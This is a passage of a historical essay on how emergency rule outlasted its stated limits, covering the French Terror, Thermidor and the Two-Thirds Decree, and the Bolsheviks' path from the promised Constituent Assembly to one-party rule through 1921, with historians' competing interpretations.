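In 1901, Alphonse Aulard saw the Terror as a national reflex that makes sense only in light of foreign and civil war. In the 1920s, Albert Mathiez gave more weight to hunger and pressure from the Paris crowds, but he too observed that countries fighting foreign and civil wars at once resort to summary justice. Greer's map is the best evidence for this view. Peter McPhee, in a 2016 extract in *Contabilità numerica*, still describes the Jacobins as a mixed group of republicans "applying exceptional laws in extraordinary circumstances".

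François Furet, the leading critic of this view from the 1970s onwards, replied by pointing to the dates. If danger had caused the Terror, the killing should have been worst in the summer of 1793 and faded as the armies won. Furet saw the Terror as a political fanaticism that aimed to regenerate the French people. Gopnik, in *Headless Horsemen*, describes a strong form of this view, in which the Terror was implicit in the whole programme of starting society afresh. (Jacob Talmon had earlier traced modern totalitarianism back to the same kind of certainty.)

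Neither ideology nor danger alone explains all of Greer's numbers. If ideology were the only cause, it would be hard to explain why the same government produced 3,548 death sentences in one western department and none in six others. Danger alone cannot explain the last two months. Greer thought the motive was the survival of the Republic, but that a year of constant struggle had created so much suspicion that the rulers failed to notice when the Terror had achieved its purpose. If he was right, emergency rule can continue after the danger has passed without anyone acting in bad faith.

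Several recent historians want to drop the old quarrel. In *Terror* (2021), Michel Biard and Marisa Linton reject both the idea that circumstances forced the revolutionaries to act as they did and the idea that the Jacobins were a model for twentieth-century dictatorships. "Robespierre was no Stalin," they write. Like Martin, they object to the phrase "the Terror" because it suggests a single system, which they think never existed. Carvalho, who surveys this work sympathetically, argues that in a country afraid of breaking apart, political violence often helped create the need for more.

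David Bell has mocked these writers as the "don't say terror school". He replies that a persecution can be a coherent process even if it was unsystematic and had no capitalized name at the time, which seems fair. But the newer historians have made another point that matters more for the history of temporary power. Biard observes in a 2016 extract that historians had confused the revolutionary government with the Terror, although the government outlived the Terror and lasted until the Convention dissolved.

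### How the Convention removed Robespierre in a day

Robespierre was one of the Committee's twelve members and held no special office or military command. By the summer of 1794 the members argued so violently that they moved their meetings to a more private room. Robespierre largely stopped attending after a row at the end of June in which Lazare Carnot, who organised the armies, allegedly called him and Saint-Just "ridiculous dictators".

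On 26 July 1794, Robespierre told the Convention that a conspiracy reached into the governing committees, and he called for a purge. He named only three deputies. Danton had been executed less than four months earlier, and the other deputies could not tell whether they would be purged too. Men who might have accepted another purge now had a personal reason to act before he said more.

The next day, 9 Thermidor, deputies shouted Robespierre down and the Convention voted to arrest him. The Paris city government helped him and his allies evade detention, so the Convention declared them outlaws and sent armed men to seize them. He died on the guillotine on 28 July, along with 21 others. Carvalho cites recent work by the historian Colin Jones, who found that people at the time saw 9 Thermidor as a joint victory of the deputies and the citizens of Paris.

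The French Convention had never given up its right to choose the Committee, although it hardly used that right for most of a year. England had no assembly that could have voted Cromwell out of power and found enough soldiers to enforce the vote. A French deputy who challenged the Committee alone would probably have died, but Robespierre's unfinished list gave many deputies the same motive at the same moment, and they could still vote him out. Not all of them were moderates. Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne, who helped to bring him down, sat on the Committee himself, and Jean-Lambert Tallien had taken part in the repression in the provinces.

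In this sense Robespierre was never entrenched, since others could force him from power and did. But voters had no lawful way to remove the Convention.

### The Two-Thirds Decree

After Thermidor the Convention dismantled much of the emergency machinery. Within days it repealed the law of 22 Prairial. It replaced a quarter of the Committee every month, according to Archontology, and confined it mostly to war and diplomacy. The Revolutionary Tribunal closed in the spring of 1795. But the Convention never brought the constitution of 1793 into force, even when crowds broke into its hall that spring to demand bread and the constitution. Most deputies now thought that constitution too democratic, and they wrote a new one with property qualifications for the electors who chose deputies, two legislative chambers and an executive of five men called the Directory.

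The deputies feared a free election, as Cromwell had, because royalist feeling was reviving and many of them had voted for the king's death. In August 1795 the Convention therefore passed the Two-Thirds Decree, which reserved 500 of the 750 seats in the new legislature for its own members. Both the constitution and the decree passed in a popular vote, but the decree drew far fewer votes, and most of the Paris districts rejected it. On 5 October an armed rising broke out in the capital, and Napoleon Bonaparte, then a young general, helped to put it down with artillery. The electors then chose fewer than 500 of the old members, so the members they had chosen decided who would fill the remaining reserved seats.

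The deputies of 1795 could make a respectable case for the decree, arguing that a new constitution needed experienced people who wanted it to work. In 1791 the previous constituent assembly, on Robespierre's proposal, had barred its members from the next legislature, and the constitution it left behind collapsed within a year. The deputies of 1795 also gave up some power, because a third of the seats were open immediately and another third would come up for election every year.

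That concession proved limited in 1797, when royalists won most of the seats at stake in the elections and the Directory used the army in September to annul the results in dozens of departments. Bonaparte seized power in 1799. He had ruled for more than two years when, in 1802, France reached a general peace and so met the condition in the decree of October 1793.

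## Lenin's theory of the vanguard party and its socialist critics

Unlike Cromwell and the Jacobins, who worked out many of their reasons for holding power after they had taken it, the Bolsheviks had a theory beforehand. Lenin argued in 1902 that workers needed a party of trained revolutionaries to lead them, and in 1917, weeks before he took power, that the dictatorship following the revolution would end by itself. From 1904, other revolutionary socialists warned him where such a party might lead.

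### Why workers needed a party

Russia in 1902 was an autocracy without a parliament, and the police broke up unions and parties. Some of its Social Democrats, as Marxist socialists were then called, wanted to concentrate on helping workers fight for better pay and conditions. Their rivals called them Economists, and Lenin (1902) set out to refute them in *What Is To Be Done?*

Lenin agreed that the workers were already rebelling. They had once smashed machines in desperation, and by the 1890s they were timing their strikes carefully and making definite demands. But by their own efforts, Lenin wrote, workers develop only "trade union consciousness", the belief that they should form unions, fight employers and press the government for labour laws, and do not come to see that their interests conflict with the whole political and social system. Educated members of the propertied classes, including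 Marx and Engels, had worked out the theory of socialism, so somebody had to bring it to the workers "from without".

Lenin supported his argument by quoting Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German Social Democrats, who held that socialism rests on scientific knowledge and that bourgeois intellectuals were the ones who had it. Both men thought workers were capable of learning. Lenin wanted the party to train workers as revolutionaries and to ignore the difference between workers and intellectuals among its members.

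Lenin also claimed that anyone who belittled the role of conscious leadership strengthened bourgeois influence over the workers, whether they meant to or not. This allowed the party to attribute any worker's disagreement to bourgeois influence. Cromwell had also distinguished the people's good from what pleased them, but he had no comparable theory of why people misjudged their own good.

### Why the party had to be secret

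Lenin argued that the party needed secrecy to survive the police. When the Economists drafted rules for a workers' organisation with an elected group in every factory, written records and monthly accounts, he called the scheme a "paradise for the police". A critic had written that the police could wipe out a dozen wise men more easily than a hundred fools. Lenin replied that the dozen would be harder to catch if they were professionals with years of training in evading arrest. These professionals would draft the leaflets, make the plans and appoint local leaders, while unions and reading circles stayed as broad and loose as possible.

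Lenin gave a similar reason for doing without elections inside the party. Democracy, he said, requires full publicity and the election of all officials. Members of the German party could follow a politician's whole career in the newspapers before they voted, but a Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of the voters. He therefore called party democracy under the tsar "a useless and harmful toy". Revolutionaries would have to rely on "complete, comradely, mutual confidence" and on their readiness to expel unworthy members. Robespierre had similarly relied on character.

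Lenin said his argument for secrecy applied only to "absolutist Russia", so it no longer held after the tsar fell in early 1917. His argument about workers' consciousness has no such limit, because workers could misjudge their interests under any government, including a socialist one.

The historian Lars Lih, in *Lenin Rediscovered*, argues that later readers mistook an ordinary work of social democracy for a blueprint for dictatorship. In his view, Lenin wanted to build the closest thing to the admired German party that the Russian police would allow, and was more confident than his rivals that workers would respond. Much of the text supports this. Lenin holds up the German party as a model, takes his most notorious claim partly from Kautsky, and expects more and more of the professional revolutionaries to come from the working class. *Consciousness from without*, a 1995 article in *Science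 and Society*, likewise argues that the claim is compatible with the Marxist principle that workers must free themselves.

Lih is probably right about what Lenin intended in 1902. If so, the theory alone cannot have led to dictatorship, because the German Social Democrats shared much of it and called a free election after their revolution in 1918. But Lenin's party had learned to work without elections or outside scrutiny, and it could keep those habits after the reason for them had gone.

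### The critics of 1904

The Russian party split at its second congress in 1903. Lenin wanted to restrict membership to people who belonged to a party organisation, while Julius Martov wanted to admit anyone who worked under its direction. Martov won that vote, but seven of Lenin's opponents then walked out, which gave Lenin's side a majority when the congress elected the party's central bodies. Lenin's supporters became known as Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and Martov's as Mensheviks, from the word for minority. Cliff's *Trotsky* recounts Martov's warning that an over-centralised party would decay into a bureaucratic group of plotters, cut off from the masses.

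Leon Trotsky, then 24, sided with the Mensheviks. In *Our Political Tasks* (1904), he started from the gap between what Marxist theory says workers need and what they currently want. A party could try to close this gap by helping workers organise and form a political will of their own, or it could act in their name, as he accused Lenin's followers of doing. He said they had learned from theory where history was going and were trying to cash their conclusions like a cheque at "the bank of history". He thought the party would be more tempted by this shortcut when workers were less politically developed.

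Trotsky called this *substitution*, and he expected it to continue inside the party. The party organisation would replace the party, the Central Committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the Central Committee. Cliff reports that Trotsky's remedy was a broad, democratic party in which rival methods could compete openly.

Stalin's rise closely fits the sequence Trotsky warned of, but that does not prove Trotsky had found the cause, since a world war and a civil war came in between. Trotsky described the danger partly as a possibility that opposition within the movement had so far held in check. He disowned the pamphlet after he joined the Bolsheviks in 1917, and his enemies used it against him in the struggle to succeed Lenin.

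Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born leader of the German party's left wing, made a different case the same year in *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy*. She accepted that Russia needed a single, centralised party, but pointed out that if the Central Committee could appoint and dissolve local committees, it could also determine who sat in the party's highest bodies. The people meant to control the leaders would then owe their places to those leaders. She also doubted that leaders were much good at inventing tactics. The St Petersburg strikes of 1896 and the Rostov general strike of 1903 had advanced the Russian movement, and both had begun without its leaders.

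Luxemburg conceded that the mass of members could not yet run a Russian party, because that required political liberty and many politically experienced workers. But she called it a mistake to replace majority rule "provisionally" with the absolute power of a Central Committee acting by "tacit delegation". She thought workers learn to govern themselves by doing it and have to unlearn their old habits of obedience. A committee that kept power until obedient members were ready for self-government might therefore never give it up.

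Lenin wrote a reply that September, *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Lenin, 1930), which was first published decades later. He denied having proposed that the Central Committee should organise the local committees. A commission on which his opponents outnumbered his side had added that power to the rules. He said he was defending only the elementary principle that members must obey a congress's decisions until another congress changes them, and he complained that the losing minority had since taken over the central bodies. His reply is fair on the facts and appeals to majority rule, but it does not answer Luxemburg's objection to provisional power.

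### A dictatorship that would end by itself

In August and September 1917, while hiding from the government he would soon overthrow, Lenin wrote *The State and Revolution* (1918), his account of what would follow the revolution. He built on a phrase from Marx, who had written in 1875 that during the transition from capitalism to communism the state could only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat", the proletariat being the class of wage workers.

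For Lenin, this dictatorship meant organising "the vanguard of the oppressed as the ruling class" to suppress the oppressors. He thought it would be more democratic than any parliament. Under capitalism, he argued, poverty kept most people out of politics, and the rich controlled the press and the meeting halls. After the revolution, the majority would have democracy and only the former exploiters would be excluded. He expected that suppressing so few people would take little bloodshed and hardly any state machinery. Armed workers would replace the standing army. Officials would earn a workman's wage, and the workers could dismiss them at any time.

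The state would then wither away as society passed through two phases. In the first, society would own the factories and the land but still pay people according to their work, so it would need a state to enforce the rules. In the second, there would be no classes left for a state to suppress, and production would be so abundant and decent behaviour so habitual that people could take what they needed.

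The end condition was thus the disappearance of classes, followed by a change in everyone's habits. Lenin declined to estimate how long this would take, because there was "no material for answering these questions". That was honest, but he also did not say who would decide when classes had disappeared. This hardly mattered in the society he described, because the workers would already hold power through the soviets, elected councils whose deputies they could recall, and there would be no separate group of rulers who had to give up power.

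The political theorist Ralph Miliband (1970), in *Lenin's The State and Revolution*, points out that this picture leaves out the party, which is central to almost everything else Lenin wrote. Miliband counts three references to the party in Lenin's book. Only one concerns who will govern, and it is unclear whether Lenin means the party or the whole working class.

The omission became serious once the party was in power. In 1919 Lenin embraced the phrase "the dictatorship of one party", and in 1921 he said that the dictatorship of the proletariat was "impossible except through the Communist Party". On those terms, the party would judge whether classes had disappeared, and no outside body could declare its rule over. If the workers said it was over, the theory of 1902 gave the party a reason to discount their view. In March 1918 Lenin had said that there would be time for more than two congresses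 before the state began to die away.

Miliband, a Marxist himself, does not attribute all of this to Russia's poverty and civil war, which he thinks made an existing problem much worse. He argues that a class can rule only through some political organisation, and that because no class has a single will, a lone ruling party always claims to express a unity that does not exist. He also credits Lenin with coming to doubt, while in power, that the party and the workers were one.

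### Kautsky's case and the replies

Kautsky, whom Lenin had quoted with approval in 1902, attacked the Bolsheviks in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* in 1918. He wrote that dictatorship, taken literally, means the suspension of democracy, and that it differs from despotism because it is regarded as "a passing phase". But he thought Marx had used the word for a condition, the dominance of the workers once they had won power, rather than a form of government. Marx had, after all, thought that Britain and America might reach socialism peacefully, and the Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871 that Marxists took as their model, had been elected by universal suffrage.

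Kautsky also held that a class can dominate but cannot govern, because governing requires an organisation. He accused the Bolsheviks of forgetting a basic Marxist teaching, that no people can skip the stages of its development or abolish them by decree.

Lenin replied that autumn with an article ridiculing the distinction between a condition and a form of government, and then with a book, *The Proletarian Revolution and the Renegade Kautsky*. In the book he insisted that a class can govern and said only "a parliamentary cretin" could deny it. By 1921, however, he held that the workers could rule only through the party, which was close to Kautsky's position.

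Trotsky, by then head of the Red Army, published his own reply, *Dictatorship vs. Democracy (Terrorism and Communism)*, in 1920. He mocked the idea that workers should wait for a parliamentary majority while their rulers cheated the public out of 51 percent of the votes and the world fell into ruin. If ruin really was that close, waiting could have been fatal. But the Bolsheviks themselves judged how close it was, and they had lost Russia's election to another socialist party.

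Trotsky also now rejected the charge that the party had substituted itself for the working class, arguing that the Communists expressed the workers' fundamental interests. In 1904 he had written that a party cannot count on the workers' objective interests, only on their conscious and organised will.

### Luxemburg's second critique

In a German prison in 1918, Luxemburg wrote about the Bolsheviks again in *The Russian Revolution*. She rejected both sides of the quarrel because she thought Kautsky would give up the revolution to save democracy, and Lenin and Trotsky would do the reverse. She wanted a dictatorship that attacked property without hesitation, but it had to be the work of the whole class and not of "a little leading minority in the name of the class". She argued that socialist democracy had to begin on the day the party took power, and could not arrive later as "some sort of Christmas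 present" for people who had loyally supported a handful of dictators in the meantime.

Luxemburg accepted that war, the German occupation and the failure of German workers to rise had forced much of the Bolsheviks' conduct on them, and that to expect a model democracy in such conditions would be "demanding something superhuman". The danger would begin, she wrote, when they made "a virtue of necessity" and turned these forced measures into a general theory for socialists everywhere. A party that comes to regard an emergency measure as correct in principle has no reason to drop it when the emergency ends, whether or not its leaders are ambitious.

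The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács answered Luxemburg in January 1922, after her former colleague Paul Levi had published the pamphlet. *Critical Observations on Rosa Luxemburg's "Critique of the Russian Revolution"* (Lukács, 1923) argued that she expected too much from the spontaneous growth of the movement, because the workers were divided and some would fight on the other side. She had criticised the Bolsheviks for dispersing the Constituent Assembly, and pointed out that the English and French parliaments had changed with the popular mood during their revolutions. Lukács replied that those bodies had changed because soldiers and armed crowds had thrown members out. Pride's Purge and the arrest of the Girondins show he was right about that, but those purges also left both assemblies with much less authority to restrain the people who had carried them out.

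Luxemburg had written that freedom is always freedom for "the one who thinks differently". Lukács answered that freedom "must serve the rule of the proletariat", and that the workers must keep state power "under all circumstances". He wanted institutions through which workers could criticise their own government, but he classed criticism from rival socialists as help for the bourgeoisie, and he left the party to decide which was which.

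Lukács also reported, citing her associates Adolf Warski and Clara Zetkin, that Luxemburg had changed her mind before her murder in January 1919. Both supported the Communist International and had reason to want her on their side, just as Levi had reason to publish the pamphlet while he was fighting the German party. She does seem to have changed her view of elected assemblies, since in November 1918 she called for workers' councils to govern Germany in place of a national assembly. But she appears to have held firm on the need for majority support. Lukács conceded that her old differences with the Bolsheviks still influenced the programme she wrote that December for her revolutionary group, the Spartacus League. In it she promised that the League would take power only if the great majority of German workers clearly wanted it to.

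## Russia from the promised assembly to one-party rule, 1917–1921

On 26 October 1917, the day after the Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd, their new government was to rule only until the Constituent Assembly convened. This was an unusually clear limit on its power, because voting was less than three weeks away and anyone could see whether the assembly had met. By March 1921 no other party could work openly in Russia, and the Bolsheviks, now called Communists, had just forbidden their own members to organise against the leadership.

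No single law created one-party rule. The government built it through a series of measures, each with its own stated reason, and called some of them temporary. Its defenders have often said that civil war left it no choice, a claim that can be partly checked against the order of events. (Russia's calendar ran thirteen days behind the West's until February 1918, and dates before then follow the Russian one.)

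### The Provisional Government's delay

When the tsar abdicated in March 1917, politicians from the Duma, his weak parliament, formed the Provisional Government. They promised a Constituent Assembly elected by universal suffrage, and nearly every party agreed that only such an assembly could decide what kind of state Russia should be.

In June the ministers set the vote for 17 September and the opening of the assembly for 30 September. In August they moved the vote to 12 November and the opening to 28 November. There were respectable reasons for delay. Russia was fighting a world war, and about 80 million people would have the right to vote, most of them for the first time. The Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs), the party most peasants supported, did not want the election to clash with the harvest. Some politicians on the right also pushed for delay.

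The postponement left Russia without an elected government through the summer and autumn, while peasants were occupying landowners' estates. It also helped the Bolsheviks, who had demanded immediate elections. They overthrew the Provisional Government on 25 October, eighteen days before the new polling day. Under the original timetable, an elected assembly would already have been sitting for almost four weeks. The Bolsheviks might have attacked the assembly anyway, but that would have been much harder to justify than removing ministers whom nobody had elected to govern.

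### Temporary measures

At first Lenin's government kept to the promise of an assembly. The decree that abolished landed estates, which Akhapkin reprints in *First Decrees of Soviet Power* (1970), placed them under local committees and soviets only until the assembly met. On 27 October Lenin signed Sovnarkom's *Decree on Elections for the Constituent Assembly* (1917), confirming the polling day and calling on local bodies to ensure "free and legal elections". (Sovnarkom is the Russian abbreviation for the Council of People's Commissars, his cabinet.)

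The same day, Lenin signed the Council of People's Commissars' *Decree on the Press* (1917). It allowed the cabinet to close newspapers that called for resistance to the government, spread sedition through slander or incited crime. The cabinet argued that at such a moment a hostile press was as dangerous as bombs and machine-guns. It promised to repeal the decree "as soon as normal conditions of social life set in" and to bring in a very liberal press law, but it never passed one.

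The justification soon changed. On 4 November the Central Executive Committee, which supervised the cabinet between congresses of soviets, debated the closures. According to the committee's *Bolshevik Debates on Censorship* (1917), Trotsky defended them as a war measure, arguing that asking a government to stop all repression during a civil war was like asking it to stop fighting. But Lenin argued that to allow bourgeois newspapers to exist was "to cease to be socialists". The committee voted 34 to 24 for a Bolshevik resolution that described the closures as more than a military measure and called any return of the presses to their capitalist owners counter-revolutionary.

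Malkin, a speaker from the Left SRs, noticed at once that the Bolsheviks were turning an emergency measure into a principle. The Left SRs were a wing of the SR party that accepted the October revolution and was breaking away from the rest. Malkin said he had blamed the repression on panic, but now Trotsky and Lenin were giving dictatorship "an ideological foundation". Luxemburg described the same danger from prison the following year.

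### The failed coalition

Many workers and soldiers who had demanded "all power to the soviets" expected a government of all the socialist parties. The railway workers' union pressed for one, and the Bolsheviks agreed to talks. Siegelbaum recounts in *Destruction of the Non-Bolshevik Left* that Lenin and most of the Bolshevik Central Committee rejected a broad coalition, and that five members resigned from the committee in protest. On 4 November four commissars also resigned, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only "by political terror". Alexander Shlyapnikov, the commissar for labour, shared their assessment but thought it would be wrong to leave his post.

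In *The Bolsheviks in Power* (2007), the historian Alexander Rabinowitch argues that the moderates were a majority in the party, according to Sarah Badcock's review of the book, *The Crisis of Revolutionary Power*. Lenin defeated them by threatening to split the party when enemies seemed to be closing in.

S. A. Smith, in *Year One in Petrograd*, doubts that the talks could have succeeded even if Lenin had shown goodwill. The Mensheviks and the right wing of the SRs thought Russia was ready only for a broad democratic government, while the Bolsheviks and Left SRs wanted to exclude the propertied classes on principle. Smith is probably right about a coalition of all the socialists, but a smaller one formed in December, when three Left SRs joined the cabinet.

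### The election, the Kadets and the Cheka

Voting began on 12 November. The SRs won 324 of the 767 seats and the Bolsheviks 183, with a little under a quarter of the vote. A separate Ukrainian SR party took 110. The Bolsheviks had lost nationally, but they came first in the two main cities, Petrograd and Moscow, and won about two-thirds of the soldiers' votes on the Western Front. That support would matter more than the national result if power were decided by force.

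On 28 November, the day the assembly had been due to open, the Council of People's Commissars ordered the arrest of everyone on the leading bodies of the Constitutional Democrats, or Kadets, the main liberal party, in *Arrest of Counter-Revolutionary Cadets* (1917). Its *Proclamation Declaring the Cadet Party an Enemy of the People* (1917) accused the Kadets of using the assembly as cover for the revolt of Alexei Kaledin, a Cossack leader in the south. The proclamation promised to open the assembly as soon as 400 members were present, but said the assembly had "no place" for enemies of the people, capitalists and landowners.

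Kaledin's revolt was real, but the decree condemned people for the office they held in a party, whether or not they had helped him. Lenin argued that when the Kadets demanded all power for the assembly, they really meant all power for Kaledin. Isaac Steinberg, in *The Workshop Of The Revolution* (1953), recalled that he and his fellow Left SRs thought the decree "political hysteria". The Kadets had won only 16 seats and could not have controlled the assembly. Like Cromwell in 1656, the government was deciding which elected members could sit, and it never lifted the ban.

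On 7 December the cabinet, Sovnarkom, created the All-Russian Extraordinary Commission to fight counter-revolution and sabotage. It soon became known as the Cheka. Martyn Latsis, one of its leaders, later explained in *Why the Cheka was Created* (1921) that officials were sabotaging the ministries, army officers were staging risings and the railway union was planning a strike. Sovnarkom's *Decree on Establishment of the Extraordinary Commission to Fight Counter-Revolution* (1917) limited the Cheka to a "preliminary investigation only" and required it to send suspects to a revolutionary tribunal, but allowed it to confiscate property and take away food cards. The cabinet told it to watch strikers, the press and the right wing of the SRs, the party that had just won the most seats.

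The Cheka was limited to investigation for about two months. According to Russia's Presidential Library, the cabinet allowed it to decide cases without a court from February 1918. The German army was then advancing on Petrograd, so the fear of invasion was well founded. But the Cheka kept this power after Germany and Russia made peace in March. The cabinet had set no end date for the Cheka, although it was officially an "extraordinary" commission.

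### Thirteen hours in January

The Constituent Assembly finally met in Petrograd on the afternoon of 5 January 1918. Earlier that day, guards had fired on unarmed marchers, some of them workers, who supported it. The deputies filed in past armed sailors and soldiers, and Badcock writes that many were convinced they would not get out alive.

The deputies elected the SR leader Viktor Chernov as chairman by 244 votes to 153. The Bolsheviks then asked the assembly to endorse the government's programme, and it refused by 237 to 136. The Bolsheviks and Left SRs walked out. Lenin told the guards not to use force, to let the remaining deputies talk as long as they liked, and to keep everyone out the next day. At about four in the morning the commander of the guard told Chernov that the guards were tired and that everybody should go home. The sitting ended after about thirteen hours.

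By the wording of the October decree, the government's mandate expired when the assembly convened. The Central Executive Committee dissolved the assembly the following night.

### Lenin's reasons

Lenin (1918) drafted the decree dissolving the assembly, which first argued that the party lists were out of date. The SRs had drawn up joint lists before October and then split, so a peasant who wanted the pro-government Left SRs could not vote for them separately. Oliver Radkey, the leading historian of the election, agreed that the result does not measure Left SR support. In the few places where the two wings ran separate lists, including Petrograd and the Baltic Fleet, the Left SRs did better.

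The complaint was fair, but better lists might not have changed who controlled the assembly. The governing parties needed 384 seats for a majority. If the Bolsheviks had kept their 183 and no other party's total had changed, the Left SRs would have needed 201 of the 324 SR seats, or 62 percent. By one contemporary count, they held about 40. They could certainly have gained many more, and some Ukrainian SRs might have supported them, but only another election could have shown whether the governing parties had a majority.

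In December, Lenin had proposed new elections on condition that the assembly first recognise Soviet power without reservation. The assembly would therefore have accepted the government before voters could judge it. After the dissolution he could have held an election with separate lists, but he called none. By then he was arguing that the soviets had made any such assembly obsolete.

Lenin made his second argument in his *Speech On The Dissolution Of The Constituent Assembly* (1918), calling the soviets "incomparably superior to any parliament in the world" and saying he had stressed this since the previous April. Working people had created the soviets and, by his account, had learned from experience since the summer to reject compromise with the bourgeoisie. Soviets could also register changes of opinion faster than an assembly elected for a single task. But the philosopher Peter Hallward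 notes that in April 1917 the Bolshevik party conference had listed the Constituent Assembly among the bodies "directly expressing the will of the majority of the nation".

Lenin also said that the assembly had cut itself off from the people by refusing to recognise Soviet power, and that it could now serve only as a screen for counter-revolution. Other socialists answered him that night, and *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918) preserves their speeches. Stroev, from a small group called the United Internationalists, said the Left SRs had lost faith in the assembly in about an hour and a half, and asked whether the people could have done so as quickly. His colleague Sukhanov pointed out that the government had known its main reasons for dissolution before it let the assembly meet. David Riazanov, a Bolshevik who voted against the decree, said the assembly had never been a fetish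 for him but deserved a chance to show what it could do.

The dissolution met little organised resistance in Petrograd. The march on 5 January was smaller than its organisers had hoped, and Rabinowitch attributes the assembly's fall partly to weak popular support in the city. *Reactions to the dispersal of the Constituent Assembly, January 1918* (1918) includes a statement from the Left SR leaders approving the decision. Even the liberal Kadets did not want the same assembly back. In February their leaders called for strong individual authority until peace and normal conditions returned, followed by a new election. Their condition for ending this exceptional power was as open to interpretation as the one in the press decree.

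Lenin had also told the committee, "For nothing in the world will make us give up Soviet power!" If he meant it, even a new election with up-to-date lists could not have changed his mind. The remaining question was whether the soviets themselves could remove the government.

### When the soviets voted the wrong way

Five days after the Constituent Assembly met, about 300 delegates, mainly right-wing SRs, gathered for a congress of peasant soviets that supported it. The Cheka had them dispersed. That spring the Mensheviks and SRs won several provincial soviet elections, and Siegelbaum reports that higher soviet bodies annulled the results. These cases undermine the second argument for dissolving the assembly, that the soviets expressed the people's will better than any parliament. If they did, the government should have accepted their decisions when it lost.

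On 14 June 1918 the All-Russian Central Executive Committee of Soviets expelled the Mensheviks and all SRs except the Left SRs, and urged local soviets to do the same. Its *Expulsion of Right Socialist Parties* (1918) accused the expelled parties of organising armed attacks with Cossack and White generals and, more recently, with the Czechoslovaks, former prisoners of war and volunteers who had revolted along the Siberian railway in May.

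The charge was true of some members. Siegelbaum writes that both parties had splintered, with some members joining the armed opposition and others working inside the soviets. The committee expelled both groups. Alexander Shubin's *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party* describes how the soviets changed over 1917 and 1918 from independent, multi-party bodies into units of a single party-state hierarchy.

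The Left SRs had resigned from the cabinet in March in protest at the peace treaty with Germany, but they kept posts in other Soviet institutions, including the Cheka. In July they assassinated the German ambassador and staged a brief armed revolt in Moscow. Rabinowitch argues that this was a badly timed protest against Bolshevik policy, and that the Bolsheviks wrongly presented it as an attempt to seize power. He dates the one-party dictatorship from the end of the Bolsheviks' partnership with the Left SRs. He also thinks the civil war would probably have been less brutal had the partnership survived, because the Left SRs were the government's best link to the peasants.

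### The Red Terror

On 30 August 1918 an assassin killed Moisei Uritsky, a Cheka leader in Petrograd, and someone else shot and wounded Lenin. In September the cabinet authorised the Cheka to step up its attacks on counter-revolutionaries and class enemies, a campaign that became known as the Red Terror.

Siegelbaum, in *State-Building*, puts the executions in Petrograd at over 500, while Rabinowitch counts more than 800 people killed there, including some whom workers murdered to settle scores. According to official figures, the Cheka executed 6,300 people in twenty provinces in 1918, a count Siegelbaum thinks is probably too low.

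In November the Central Executive Committee's *All-Russian Cheka Created* (1918) gave the commission authority over local branches throughout the country. The commission had begun with power only to investigate and was now a national police force. The government renamed it in 1922, and a series of successors led to the KGB.

Even so, the repression of other socialists was not yet complete. Mensheviks and SRs still had a following in the trade unions and sent delegates to national congresses of soviets as late as 1920. The last large White (anti-Bolshevik) army left Crimea that November. Early in 1921, without issuing any decree, the government arrested the leading Mensheviks and SRs and imprisoned or exiled them.

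### War or doctrine

The table lists the measures up to that point. Fighting began almost as soon as the Bolsheviks took power, but most historians date full-scale civil war from the Czechoslovak revolt of May 1918.

| Date and measure | Reason given | Called temporary? | Later reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1917: Lenin's government | Russia needed a government until the assembly met | Yes | No |
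| 27 October 1917: press decree | Hostile papers endangered a new government | Yes, until "normal conditions" | No |
| 28 November 1917: arrest of Kadet leaders | Conspiracy with Kaledin | No | No |
| 7 December 1917: Cheka | Sabotage and counter-revolution | Only in its title | No, but renamed in 1922 |
| 6 January 1918: assembly dissolved | Old lists, superior soviets, refusal to recognise Soviet power | No | No |
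| February 1918: Cheka may bypass courts | German advance and internal enemies | No end date | Not when peace came in March |
| 14 June 1918: rival socialists expelled from soviets | Armed revolt | No | Partly, until the arrests of 1921 |
| September 1918: Red Terror | Assassinations | No end date | The Cheka went on executing people after the civil war |
| Early 1921: arrest of Menshevik and SR leaders | No formal decree | No | No |

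The Bolsheviks took the first six measures before full-scale civil war began. By then they had closed newspapers, outlawed a party, created a political police and dispersed the elected assembly that was supposed to replace them. The arrests of 1921 came after the main White armies had lost. So the war cannot have been the original reason they refused to hand over power, and its end did not make them more willing to share it.

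The American historian Richard Pipes argued in *The Russian Revolution* (1990) that October was a coup by a party already bent on dictatorship. S. A. Smith places Pipes in a "totalitarian" school that accused other historians of explaining politics away as a product of social conditions. The early dates support Pipes, as do some of the Bolsheviks' own statements. In a speech about suppressing the Kadets, Trotsky told the Left SRs that within a month the terror would take "more frightful forms" and that the guillotine awaited their enemies. In January Lenin said that anyone who thought a socialist revolution could avoid civil war was a liar or a coward. A government that believes civil war is inevitable has less reason to make the concessions that might prevent it.

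Rabinowitch argues that the Petrograd Bolsheviks had to become rulers "without benefit of an advance plan or even a concept", and were reacting to hunger, invasion and administrative collapse. He thinks ideology and a habit of dictatorship explain little of how the party changed in its first year. He can account for several things that Pipes has trouble explaining, including the strength of the party's moderates, the decision to let the election go ahead and the coalition with the Left SRs. Rabinowitch continues the story through 1919 in *The Bolsheviks Survive* (2026). In an endorsement of the book, the historian Donald Raleigh says Rabinowitch shows how the civil war eroded the flexible political habits of 1917 and 1918.

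Badcock admires Rabinowitch's work but objects that it plays down ideology. This seems right for the decisions of the first winter. A frightened government could have closed a few newspapers and still handed power to the assembly. Many Bolsheviks who faced the same dangers as Lenin wanted a broader government, so ideas as well as danger helped decide which response won. Badcock also points to Peter Holquist's argument that the revolutionary period began in 1914, when wartime methods of government began to spread into civilian life. On that view, the Bolsheviks inherited some of their methods from the world war, which would help explain why they used force so readily before the civil war had properly begun.

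The civil war made one-party rule much harsher and probably harder to reverse. But one-party rule also contributed to the war, because once the government had dissolved the assembly and annulled soviet elections, its opponents had few peaceful ways to remove it.

### Kronstadt and the ban on factions

The sailors of Kronstadt, a naval base on an island near Petrograd, had been among the Bolsheviks' strongest supporters in 1917. In March 1921 they rebelled, demanding new elections to the soviets by secret ballot and freedom for the other left-wing parties. This was the soviet democracy that Lenin had invoked to justify dissolving the Constituent Assembly.

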